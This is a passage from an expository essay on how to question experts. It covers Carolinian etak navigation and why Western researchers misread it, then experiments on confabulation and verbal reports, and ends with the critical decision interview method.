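4. He judges the canoe's speed from the water rushing past and allows for the current. From this he estimates when the reference island has moved from one star point to the next. Each of these intervals is one etak.
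5. When the reference island has almost reached its last star point, he starts to look out for the destination.

Suppose a canoe sails 120 miles due east, and the reference island lies 60 miles north of the midpoint of the route. At the start, the island is 60 miles east and 60 miles north of the canoe, so its bearing is 45 degrees east of north. At the midpoint it is due north, and at the end it is 45 degrees west of north. If the 32 star points are evenly spaced, they are 11.25 degrees apart, and the island's bearing passes through eight intervals during the voyage.

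The length of each interval follows from a little trigonometry. When the canoe has *x* miles left before the midpoint, the island is *x* miles ahead and 60 miles to the side:

tan(bearing) = *x* / 60

This gives the figures below for the first half of the voyage, in a canoe that leaves at noon and sails at a steady five miles an hour.

| Bearing of the reference island | Miles sailed | Length of the etak just finished | Approximate time |
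|---|---|---|---|
| 45° east of north | 0 | – | noon |
| 33.75° east of north | 20 | 20 miles | 4 pm |
| 22.5° east of north | 35 | 15 miles | 7 pm |
| 11.25° east of north | 48 | 13 miles | 9.40 pm |
| due north | 60 | 12 miles | midnight |

In the second half the same lengths come in reverse order, and the canoe arrives at noon the next day.

Navigators simplify when they teach by treating the star points as evenly spaced. In Riesenberg's list of their bearings, neighbouring points are from 2 to 27 degrees apart. Goodenough thinks this probably causes little trouble, because the sailing directions come from experience of the actual routes. On the voyage from Puluwat to Tol, the reference island is Pisaras, 120 miles from both, and it moves through eight intervals of roughly twenty miles each.

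The reference island does not have to exist. On the long voyage north from the Carolines to Guam and Saipan, no real island is in the right place, so navigators use imaginary "ghost islands". This works because they need only an agreed bearing to the island from each end of the route. An interviewer who didn't know how etak works might well record that the navigators believe these islands are real.

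The unequal lengths in the table seem to be a difficulty for a navigator without pen and paper, who would have to know that the first etak takes four hours and the fourth less than two and a half. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who had studied navigation in both traditions, suggested a way around this in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*. From a canoe, the horizon looks like a straight line. If the navigator imagines the reference island moving along a straight line parallel to the course, its distance from the centre of that line is proportional to the tangent of its bearing, and therefore to the number of miles left before the midpoint. So when the canoe's speed is steady, the island moves along the line at a steady rate. By 6 pm, a quarter of the way through the voyage, it has gone a quarter of the way along the line. A navigator who knows how long the voyage should take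 can picture the hours evenly spaced along the horizon. Hutchins (2005) points out that this would let him point accurately to the unseen island at any time.

### Why researchers misread the moving islands

Western researchers found etak illogical. Hutchins quotes a remark from Gladwin's 1970 book that the navigator "does not let logical consistency or inconsistency" interfere with what is useful in practice. So even after months of listening to explanations that worked at sea, Gladwin thought something was wrong with the navigators' reasoning.

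He could easily have got that impression. An etak measures a change in the direction of an island, but it sounds like a unit of distance. In the worked example, the first etak is 20 miles long and another is 12. Navigators also say that the first etak should end where the starting island drops out of sight, but a low atoll disappears after ten or twelve miles. They say the second should end at the furthest point where birds from the island fish. Someone who wanted a fixed unit would conclude that the navigators contradicted themselves. But Goodenough says that navigators understand the rules about sight and birds to be rough.

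Hutchins's explanation, in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, is that the researchers relied on assumptions from their own tradition without noticing them. People who learn navigation from charts picture the sea from above, with the islands fixed and the boat moving. These assumptions about what stands still make up a frame of reference. According to UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a course guide to Hutchins's book, they can seem so essential that people find it hard to imagine doing the task without them. A researcher with a chart in mind hears "the islands move" as a false statement about islands. But the navigator knows that his canoe is travelling, just as an astronomer who talks about the sunset knows that the Earth turns.

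In their 1984 paper "Why the islands move", Hutchins and Geoffrey Hinton argued that treating the canoe as still makes the problem simpler. The stars are so far away that a day's sailing hardly changes the points where they rise and set. The navigator can therefore treat both the canoe and these points as fixed, and has to imagine only the islands moving. Someone working on a chart must move the boat across the paper and take new bearings from every position.

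Goodenough thinks that even this overstates the difference. In his example, a traveller goes from Boston to New York, and on the way the direction of Albany swings from west through north-west to north. Westerners say that the direction of Albany changes, while Carolinians say that Albany is dragged round the compass. Goodenough treats these as two figures of speech for the same understanding, and writes that he knows "of no other way to use a compass".

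Hutchins believes that the choice of frame affects what people can work out. In his view, many conclusions that are trivial on a chart are nearly impossible to reach in the Micronesian system, and the reverse is also true. Riesenberg's attempt to find the navigators' unknown reefs shows what a conclusion of the first kind looks like. If sailing directions lead to the same reef from two known islands, then the reef should be where the two lines cross on a chart. He drew the lines, but the crossings mostly failed to match any known feature of the seabed. (The sea charts were poor, and some of the reefs may be mythical, so this doesn't show that the directions were bad.)

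"Nearly impossible" is probably too strong, though. Carolinian navigators could lay out the positions of the islands for European explorers who asked. They also memorize groups of islands as the head, tail and fins of a triggerfish, a kind of map seen from above. Evidently they can take the chart-maker's view when they want to, and choose not to use it for keeping track of a voyage. Goodenough is therefore right that the difference is not a deep one between two kinds of mind, though it was large enough, as Hutchins says, to mislead several careful researchers.

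Hutchins writes that he cannot be sure his account is correct, because he worked it out from what others had written, including German ethnographers who visited the islands around 1900, and never sailed with the navigators himself. The geometry is certain, but the straight horizon is a proposal about what navigators picture, and only they could confirm it.

Researchers' assumptions also affected how they interpreted Reef Hole Probing. Gladwin's field notes describe it as a way to find the gap in a reef through which a canoe can enter the lagoon, which is a sensible guess from the name. One of Riesenberg's informants denied this and said the purpose was simply to remember where the islands lie in relation to each other. As proof, he pointed out that the hole at Puluwat is on the north side of the atoll, while the main entrance is on the south.

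### A mistranslated star

Gladwin took the title of his book from what he thought was the local name of Altair, the star that stands for east. Lewis and several later writers repeated that the name means "Big Bird". *East is Not a ‘Big Bird’* (Holton, Hachibmai and colleagues, 2015) showed that this translation was wrong, forty-five years after Gladwin's book came out.

Ali Haleyalur, a navigator from the Caroline island of Lamotrek, co-wrote the paper. One evening in 2015, while teaching his co-authors the stars, he showed them a large constellation called Mannap, which does mean "big bird". It is centred on Sirius, which rises well to the south of east and more than 13 hours before Altair. Somebody asked why people also called Altair, whose name is Mailap, the big bird. Haleyalur answered that he had "always wondered that myself". To him, the name Mailap had nothing to do with birds. He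 had already asked several outside researchers about it, and none had given him a satisfactory explanation.

Holton and colleagues think the mistake probably came from the language of the interviews, though nobody can now prove it. Gladwin spoke with the Puluwat navigators in Trukese, a second language for both him and them, which he had not used for twenty years. In Trukese the two names are Máánap and mannap, and the spelling of the time did not distinguish their vowels. In the Puluwat language they are Mááyláp and mallap, which are easier to tell apart.

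The error lasted partly because Gladwin printed only English equivalents and left the local words to a colleague who was compiling a dictionary. Readers who knew the language could not check "Big Bird" against the original word. The error did no harm to anyone's navigation, but mistranslating the word for a swell or a current might. Interviewers can guard against such mistakes by writing the expert's own term next to the translation and showing the expert both.

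### What navigators could not or would not say

Gladwin's word "nonverbal" does fit part of the skill. He reported in his book that Puluwat navigators steer by the feel of the waves under the canoe. In his earlier essay he mentioned slight changes of pressure on the steering paddle, which Stahl says a pupil could learn only through guided practice. *Movement in the Flow of Seafaring’s Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2024) describes traditional seafaring as paying attention with the whole body and many senses at once.

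Navigators can say quite a lot about how they steer by ocean swells. According to Goodenough, they recognise up to eight swells, each with its own direction and rhythm. They check a swell's direction against the stars while the sky is clear, and hold the canoe at the right angle to it when clouds come. A navigator can therefore tell a questioner which swell to use and at what angle, but can't put into words what that swell feels like when two others are crossing it.

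Fernandez-Velasco and Spiers (2024), in *Wayfinding across ocean and tundra*, report the same of the Marshall Islands, another part of Micronesia, where navigators detect distant islands by the way they disturb the swell. The Marshallese name the wave patterns and teach them with charts made of sticks and shells, but they find it hard to describe how they feel the waves. Fernandez-Velasco and Spiers see this as a problem for anthropologists who use language to study how people think. They also object to the common view that traditional knowledge is purely practical, because much of it consists of concepts and theories that people teach as such. The Carolinian compass is a good example.

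Navigators also kept some of their knowledge secret. Parts of Riesenberg's eleven systems were known only to initiated men, and some used a special form of speech that other islanders could not follow. Navigators enjoyed calling islands by the names of their reef holes so that nobody else present would know which places they meant. A researcher could have written down every word of such a conversation without learning where the canoe was going.

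Even the pupils did not understand some of what they learned, because they memorized chants before the teacher explained the meaning. If the teacher died before doing so, Goodenough writes, the pupil worked out his own interpretation, which might be quite different from the teacher's without causing trouble at sea. Riesenberg's informants often disagreed too. For Reef Hole Probing, one gave a sequence of islands that passed through a string of atolls south-east of Truk, and another took a short cut that left most of them out. An interviewer who had talked to only one of them would have taken his version for the rule.

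### Whether European navigators are different

Gladwin's contrast depends as much on the European navigator as on the Trukese one. Stahl noticed that the Puluwat navigators closely resembled the American steamboat pilots in Mark Twain's memoir "Old Times on the Mississippi" (1875). A pilot had to know about twelve hundred miles of river by heart, in both directions, by day and by night. Twain's teacher told him to learn it like the alphabet, and a pilot who came on duty on a dark night had to know at once where the boat was. Like the navigators, pilots judged what lay ahead by comparing what they saw with what they remembered. They learned to steer with an experienced pilot beside them shouting when to turn the wheel. Twain wrote that many things on the river could not be explained in words.

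The pilots could read and write, and Twain kept a notebook to help him memorize the river. So navigators who cannot explain everything they sense are not found only in the Pacific or in societies without writing. Stahl thought instead that both groups showed a way of thinking typical of traditional societies, which modern education had replaced. His evidence is thin, since it consists of two books, a work of literature and one by Gladwin, who never learned to navigate. A simpler explanation is that both groups had to remember what a modern navigator can look up.

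The contrast looks even weaker when similar tasks are compared. Gladwin compared the European's planning with the Trukese navigator's steering. But the European's chart work corresponds to what a Carolinian navigator learns on shore and can recite at length. The navigator's steering is closer to what a European does at the wheel in a rough sea, which is surely also hard to put into words. Carolinians plan their voyages too. A canoe must zigzag to travel against the wind, and Goodenough reports that navigators may plan the turns in advance, using etak to decide where each one comes. The European does differ in writing his plan down, which lets him show it to an interviewer, but Gladwin mistook this difference in record-keeping for a difference in what the two men could explain.

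Gladwin also thought that the Puluwat method depended on local features of sea and sky and would be of limited use elsewhere. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Caroline island of Satawal, tested this on a much larger scale than anyone had before. He guided the *Hōkūleʻa*, a replica of an old Polynesian canoe, from Hawaii to Tahiti, more than 2,000 miles through waters he had never sailed. The organizers showed him charts beforehand and told him about the winds and currents. He chose the Marquesas Islands, about 400 miles east of the route, as his reference. After thirty days at sea, he told the crew that they would soon see the Tuamotu atolls, which lie just before Tahiti, and they reached one that night. He could hardly have done this with only a feel for his home waters. He understood the principles well enough to apply them to new islands and a different part of the ocean.

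### How a questioner can notice the mistake

The navigators mainly illustrate one of the four reasons why asking fails, which is that the listener misunderstands a true account. Two other reasons played a smaller part, because the navigators' feel for the swells was never in words and they kept the reef-hole names secret. There is no sign of the fourth, confabulation about how they sail. Some of their sea lore is doubtful, such as a two-tailed whale that lives at a particular spot, but it is not an invented explanation of their own behaviour.

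Questioners who misunderstand an expert usually feel that they have understood, so they need outside evidence to notice the mistake. In this case, the clearest evidence was that the navigators seemed to reason badly but kept reaching their destinations. When an expert's explanation sounds absurd but the expert regularly succeeds, the questioner should suspect the translation, or an assumption such as that islands stay fixed, before suspecting the expert. Asking "What stays still?" or "What are you measuring?" might have revealed the difference in assumptions in 1964.

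A questioner can also test their understanding by applying the expert's account to a case the expert has not yet explained. After a lesson on etak, for example, an interviewer could choose a new pair of islands, say where the reference island will be at midnight, and ask the navigator whether that is right. If the interviewer has misunderstood an etak as a fixed distance, the answer will be wrong and the navigator can say so. Repeating "the islands move" back to the navigator would not reveal the mistake, because those are his own words.

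Goodenough asks for more than this, because he thinks that ethnographers can record a body of knowledge only by learning it themselves until the people who have it accept their performance. Lewis came much closer to this than Gladwin or Hutchins, yet he repeated the error about the Big Bird, which no voyage could have exposed. Sailing tests whether a learner has understood the courses and the swells, but somebody had to ask Haleyalur what the name meant.

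## How to ask questions an expert can answer

The Puluwat navigators' answers sounded absurd but were true. People also give false answers that sound reasonable, which a questioner is much less likely to notice. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about how often people do this when explaining their own behaviour, and much of the disagreement arises because the psychologists asked different questions.

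### Why people give plausible but wrong reasons

Polanyi said that we know more than we can tell. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that the reverse is also true. In their best-known experiment, an interviewer in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

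In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". They then had to name a detergent, and the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers on average, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. (This could also be true, since a student may have needed both the mother and the moon to think of Tide.)

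People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

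Both errors, overlooking a real influence and citing a false one, occurred in an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords moving. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord, swinging it and catching it as it came near. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew to be no help. All of them said that the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

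Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging what would be a plausible cause. The weave of a stocking seems a better reason for liking it than its place on a table. These judgements come mostly from theories shared within a culture. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party may consider why people generally enjoy parties, and answer that they liked the other guests. At most, they might check their memory to make sure that nobody they strongly disliked was there.

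*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment on how people explain choices they never made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants usually did not notice the switch and explained the choice as if they had made it. Some praised earrings that the woman they had really chosen was not wearing. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices, so an interviewer who had only the answers could hardly have picked out the confabulated ones.

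These experiments show that confabulation is easy to produce, but not how common it is. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Comparing the expert with an observer

If people explain themselves with shared theories, someone who was not there should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then said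 how each of the five factors had influenced each rating.

The researchers could calculate the true influence of a fact by comparing the average ratings of people who received it and people who did not. They also asked observers, who had seen no file, how such facts would influence them. The table gives the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

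| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true influences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants were right about intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good academic credentials suggest it. The observers were right about it too, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, the participants were wrong in much the same way as the observers. The participants showed no sign of privileged access, which is information about one's own workings that an outside observer could not get from the same inputs and behaviour.

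The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares only five pairs of numbers, and each number is an average over many people, so the table cannot show how well any one woman understood her own thinking. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the data found signs that the participants had some access to their own thought processes.

Nisbett and Wilson expected car mechanics to be reasonably accurate about how they weigh the signs of ignition trouble, because mechanics learn explicit rules for this. But a questioner could get those rules from a manual. To check whether an interview adds anything, the questioner can ask a second mechanic, who has not seen the car, to guess the first one's answers. If the guesses match, the questioner has probably learned what mechanics generally believe, which may differ from what the first mechanic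 did.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, agreed that people often theorize about themselves but blamed the questions people were asked. In their account, whatever people are attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. People can report those items immediately and can recover some of them later from long-term memory. If they never attended to something, they have nothing to recover, and anyone who insists on an answer will get an inference.

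Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may attend to 7 times 45, then 315, then the remaining 450, and finally 765, and they can report all of these. But someone who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 without any intermediate steps to report. With practice, more tasks become like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compared this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but hides its intermediate results.

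They distinguished three levels of verbalisation, according to how much work a person must do before speaking:

- At Level 1, people say aloud what is already in their mind as words or numbers, such as "carry the three".
- At Level 2, they put into words something they are attending to in another form, such as a picture of where a puzzle piece will go. This can slow them down, and they may leave things out, but their thinking should otherwise take the same course.
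- At Level 3, they have to do extra thinking to answer. They may have to select thoughts of a certain kind, watch their own movements, or come up with a reason for what they did.

A think-aloud report is what a person says while doing a task, when told to voice passing thoughts and not to explain them. It stays within the first two levels. Ericsson and Simon found that such reports agree closely with behaviour. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated a rule before placing each card and then followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

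Think-aloud reports are incomplete, however. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult, which is often when a questioner most wants to hear from them. They also leave out whatever they recognise at once. The psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that such a report is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so a step the expert doesn't mention may still have happened.

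Ericsson and Simon's best objection to Nisbett and Wilson is that some of the questions could not be answered from memory. In one of the experiments under review, people took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations, and then accepted four times as much electric current as people who had not been told this. The interviewer pointed out that they had taken more than average and asked why. A typical participant guessed that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks. But he had never seen the other group, so he had no memory of anything that made him different from them. The question about the messy crib has the same defect, because readers could only imagine how they would have felt if they had not read about it.

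Ericsson and Simon also blamed delays between the behaviour and the question. That seems less convincing, since the interviewer in the stocking experiment asked for reasons as soon as people had chosen. They also pointed out that everyone who described solving Maier's cord problem in several steps mentioned the hint. Only people who said the solution came in a single step left it out, perhaps because it had been in their attention too briefly. This helps explain the missing reports, but not why people credited the useless twirling.

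### How to rewrite a "why" question

Suppose a mechanic has just traced a fault to the fuel pump, and an apprentice wants to learn how. "What were you thinking as you listened to the engine?" is a better question than the more obvious "Why did you suspect the fuel pump?" The mechanic can answer the second question by saying what usually points to a fuel pump, without remembering anything about this car.

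The new question is about one occasion instead of fuel pumps in general. It also asks what the mechanic was thinking, while the old question asked what had caused those thoughts. The mechanic might reply, "I was waiting for the hum when I turned the key, and it didn't come." This is less tidy than a reason, but the apprentice can now conclude that the missing hum matters and listen for it next time. Ericsson and Simon recommended this division of labour, in which the performer reports the thoughts and the questioner builds the theory.

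Questions should also avoid supplying the answer. Ericsson and Simon compared three ways to find out whether someone had a particular intermediate goal. The questioner can ask whether the person had that goal, ask whether they had any intermediate goals and which, or let them describe the whole episode and see whether the goal comes up. If the mechanic is asked the first kind of question, "Did you set out to check the fuel supply?", he may say yes only because it sounds sensible. If he mentions the fuel supply unprompted, that is much better evidence that checking it was one of his goals.

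Finally, the questioner has to accept "I don't know." In an experiment by Rommetveit and Kvale, a boy learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he truthfully said he didn't know. They pressed him, and he gave a description that contradicted the actual patterns, though his predictions had been correct. An interviewer who gets "It just sounded wrong" from the mechanic should write that down and try another method.

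The rewritten question works best when asked right after the event. Sometimes the expert can also repeat the action before answering, which helped typists say where the keys were.

### Whether the question was about the right thing

A participant's failure to name an influence shows a lack of awareness only if the question gave them a fair chance. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks proposed four criteria for this:

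- Reliability: the answers should not depend on things that had no influence on the behaviour, such as a wish to look sensible.
- Relevance: the question should be about the information that actually guided the behaviour.
- Immediacy: the question should come during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards.
- Sensitivity: the conditions should make it as easy as possible for people to retrieve what they know, for instance by giving them the same cues as when they acted.

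Newell and Shanks argued that many apparent demonstrations of unconscious influence fail at least one of these criteria, and that the stocking experiment fails on relevance. Imagine a shopper who works from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far and switching whenever the new pair seems at least as good. Since the pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. Her thoughts are all about quality, and the position matters only because it settles the order in which she looks. If she then denies that the position influenced her, she is describing her thoughts correctly. (Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that a habit of shopping around might explain the effect, but they did not ask people about it.)

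Broad questions can fail to detect knowledge that detailed questions reveal, as studies of a well-known gambling game illustrate. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. But the researchers had asked only broad questions about what players knew and felt about the game. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked detailed questions about each deck and found that players who chose well usually knew which decks were better.

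*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking experiment, also argues that sceptics have looked for the wrong thing, because introspection is about the process of deciding and not its causes. The article adds that sceptics confuse introspection with other ways of answering, such as reasoning about oneself or looking back on what happened. If so, the shoppers' mistakes are weak evidence about whether people can observe a decision while they are making it.

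This defence may succeed as philosophy, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know the causes. If a shop owner wants to know whether stockings sell better on the right, her customers can't tell her, however good their introspection. She can find out by moving the stockings around and counting how many sell in each position.

### When people do know how they chose

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave people a much better chance to be right. In five studies with 1,144 people in total, they tested what people know about choices that involve weighing several considerations. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, using a table that described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had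 mattered to them and whether they had used any of three common short cuts: going by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute and not by how much.

The researchers then worked out from the choices what each person had really done. To see how this is possible, suppose that someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20:

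value of a home = 0.75 × size + 0.20 × kitchen

If Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, its value is 0.715. If Home B scores 0.5 for size and has a perfect score for its kitchen, its value is 0.575, so this person picks A. Someone who gave both attributes equal weight would pick B. We can learn little from one choice, but a computer can search for the weights and shortcuts that best fit all 100 choices.

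In the two studies of homes, the correlation between people's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86. For films it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages fell only slightly when they were excluded. People were worse at describing their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% gave a fully correct description, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

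Morris and colleagues also asked 147 people in decision science to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Their average prediction for the shortcuts was almost exactly right. Many specialists were evidently too pessimistic about people's self-knowledge.

The studies also included a stronger version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned a bonus for describing that participant's process accurately. The participants had no such bonus, but their correlations for the weights were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests some privileged access, although participants might also have drawn on old memories or on beliefs about their own tastes. The observers did fairly well too,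 so much of what people reported was also visible in their choices.

These results are more compatible with the stocking experiment than they seem. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to notice how they were choosing, then asked about attributes that had been listed in front of them as they chose. They did not ask whether people favoured the option on the right. A person may know that size mattered more than the kitchen without knowing that the layout of the page also mattered. Experts can therefore probably rank the considerations they deliberately weigh, at least when these are few and have names. The studies give much less reason to trust the account of a doctor who responds to a patient's colour without having thought of it as a consideration.

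Accuracy also varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured, including people's ratings of their own insight, predicted it. An interviewer therefore shouldn't choose between two experts by asking which is more self-aware.

### How asking changes the performance

Asking experts about a skill can change how they perform it, even when their answers are true. Ericsson and Simon predicted this effect from Level 3 questions but not from ordinary thinking aloud. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence.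 All the methods tended to make people slower. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though other researchers ran many of the studies.

Thinking aloud could still do harm in some tasks, even though its average effect is near zero. It can also slow people down considerably. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people who thought aloud solved as many problems as a silent group but took about 50% longer. That delay would matter more in urgent work, such as air traffic control, than in planning a garden.

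Asking people to explain what they are doing can improve their performance, which is useful to a teacher. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs, those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. But a questioner who wants to know how people normally solve the puzzle will have recorded a more careful method than they usually use.

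To keep a think-aloud session from turning into an explanation, the questioner should ask the performer to say whatever comes to mind, give them a practice task, and say no more than "keep talking" when they go quiet. Practice tasks from the performer's own field seem to help. In *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, golfers found the training clearer when it included tasks from golf. Performers may also find talking during a task easier and more natural than recalling it afterwards, as participants did in *Talk It Out* (2025), a preliminary study of verbal assessments.

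Describing something that is hard to put into words can make people worse at recognizing it. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had some of them describe the robber's face. Those people were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had done an unrelated task. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014 and confirmed the effect, but its size depended on timing. It was about 16 points when people described the face shortly before the line-up and about 4 points when they described it straight after the video. Ericsson (2002) relates the effect to the instructions, since demanding a detailed description is very different from letting people voice their thoughts freely.

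Describing a movement can also make a person worse at it. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson had golfers learn a putting task, describe in detail how they had done it, and then try again. The more skilled golfers needed more attempts to return to their earlier standard than equally skilled golfers who had talked about something else. Describing the task did not have this effect on the less skilled golfers.

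Attention alone can disrupt a movement, as it did when typists had to think about their hands. Sian Beilock and colleagues had experienced footballers dribble a ball around cones while keeping track of which side of the foot had touched it. With their stronger foot, the players did worse than when they listened for a particular, unrelated word, but with their weaker foot they did better when they attended to the foot, as novices did. This partly supports Montero, who holds that experts can think about what they are doing without spoiling it. The disruption seems to come from attending to a detail that the expert normally ignores.

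A questioner can ask a footballer during play what he is trying to do, but should wait until afterwards to ask how he was moving his feet. If an expert has to recognise a face, a sound or a flavour, it is safer to let them do so before asking them to describe it.

### Choosing a type of question

The right question depends on what the questioner needs. The official reasons may be enough for someone writing a training manual, but someone who wants to predict what an expert will do next needs to know the thoughts behind a particular decision.

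| Question | What it can recover | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | Rules the expert learned, and reasons that the trade accepts | People offer a plausible cause, which an outsider might have guessed |
| "How do you usually do it?" | The standard procedure | People mix several occasions with ideas about how one ought to do it |
| "What were you thinking as you did it?", just afterwards | Goals, expectations and intermediate results | People forget some thoughts and fill the gaps, and automatic steps are missing |
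| "Say whatever comes to mind while you work" | Passing thoughts, in order | People work more slowly, and go quiet at difficult moments |
| "Explain each step as you do it" | Reasons that a learner can use | People work more carefully than they normally would |
| "Did you notice the noise?" | Something that the expert did not think to mention | The question suggests the answer |
| "How much did each of these matter?" | The relative importance of considerations the expert weighed deliberately | Influences that are not on the list stay hidden |
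| "What would you have done if it had been raining?" | The expert's expectations and general rules | The answer is a prediction, and no memory can confirm it |
| "What does it look, sound or feel like?" | Features that have names | The words may fit many other things, and finding them can make later recognition worse |
| "Which part of your foot touches the ball?" | Details of a movement that the expert can observe | Watching the movement can disrupt it |

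## How to interview experts about particular cases

A mechanic can usually say more about one engine he repaired last week than about how he finds faults in general. Cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview and observation methods for identifying the cues and decisions behind skilled work, relies heavily on this. An ordinary job description lists what workers have to achieve but not how they decide. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, the psychologist Gary Klein (1993) gives the example of engineers designing a display for a military operator. They may know that the operator must protect an aircraft, but not that the operator does this by comparing the timing of the nearest threats with that of the nearest friendly interceptor.

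### Choosing the task and the experts

An analyst should read about the field before interviewing experts. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, recalls a study of aerial photograph interpreters in which it would have made no sense to spend the experts' time on questions like "What is limestone?" Reading also helps the analyst recognize what the manuals lack. For example, one weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman doubts that any official procedure would allow such a rule.

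The analyst then needs people who are actually good at the task. Hoffman recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as career histories, measured performance and colleagues' ratings. In practice, most researchers rely on colleagues' opinions, which can be wrong about a whole profession. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that experience produces skilled intuition only where events are predictable enough and people have had a chance to learn the regularities. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he had come to know each one, but results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless. An interviewer could have drawn a long list of cues from him, and it might have described his thinking correctly and still been useless for choosing officers.

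### The critical decision method

Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed the best-known of these interviews, the critical decision method, in the 1980s while studying commanders at fires. The interviewer takes the expert through one real event several times, in more detail each time, using prepared questions called probes. According to *Critical Decision Method*, on Gary Klein's website, the event should be out of the ordinary and have required an expert's decision. An interview goes roughly as follows:

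1. The interviewer asks for one incident in which the expert's judgement mattered, and lets the expert tell it from beginning to end.
2. The interviewer writes a timeline and asks the expert to correct it. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from a US health research agency to the older method on which Klein's is based, recommends including what the person noticed and thought as well as outward events such as alarms.
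3. Together they mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed, or where the expert could have acted differently.
4. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next, what they were trying to achieve and whether they considered doing anything else.
5. The interviewer asks what a less experienced person would have missed, and how the expert would have acted if some detail had been different.

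The table shows part of a timeline for an invented case, in which a nurse is looking after a premature baby.

| Time | Event | What the nurse thought | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| midnight | The baby's abdomen measures a little more than before | Probably nothing | "What else did you check?" |
| 2 a.m. | There is undigested milk in the stomach | Something may be starting | "How did this differ from a baby who just digests slowly?" |
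| 3 a.m. | The baby is paler and moves less | It looks like an infection | "What would a new nurse have made of that?" |
| 3.10 a.m. | The nurse calls a doctor | Feeding should stop | "What would have made you wait?" |

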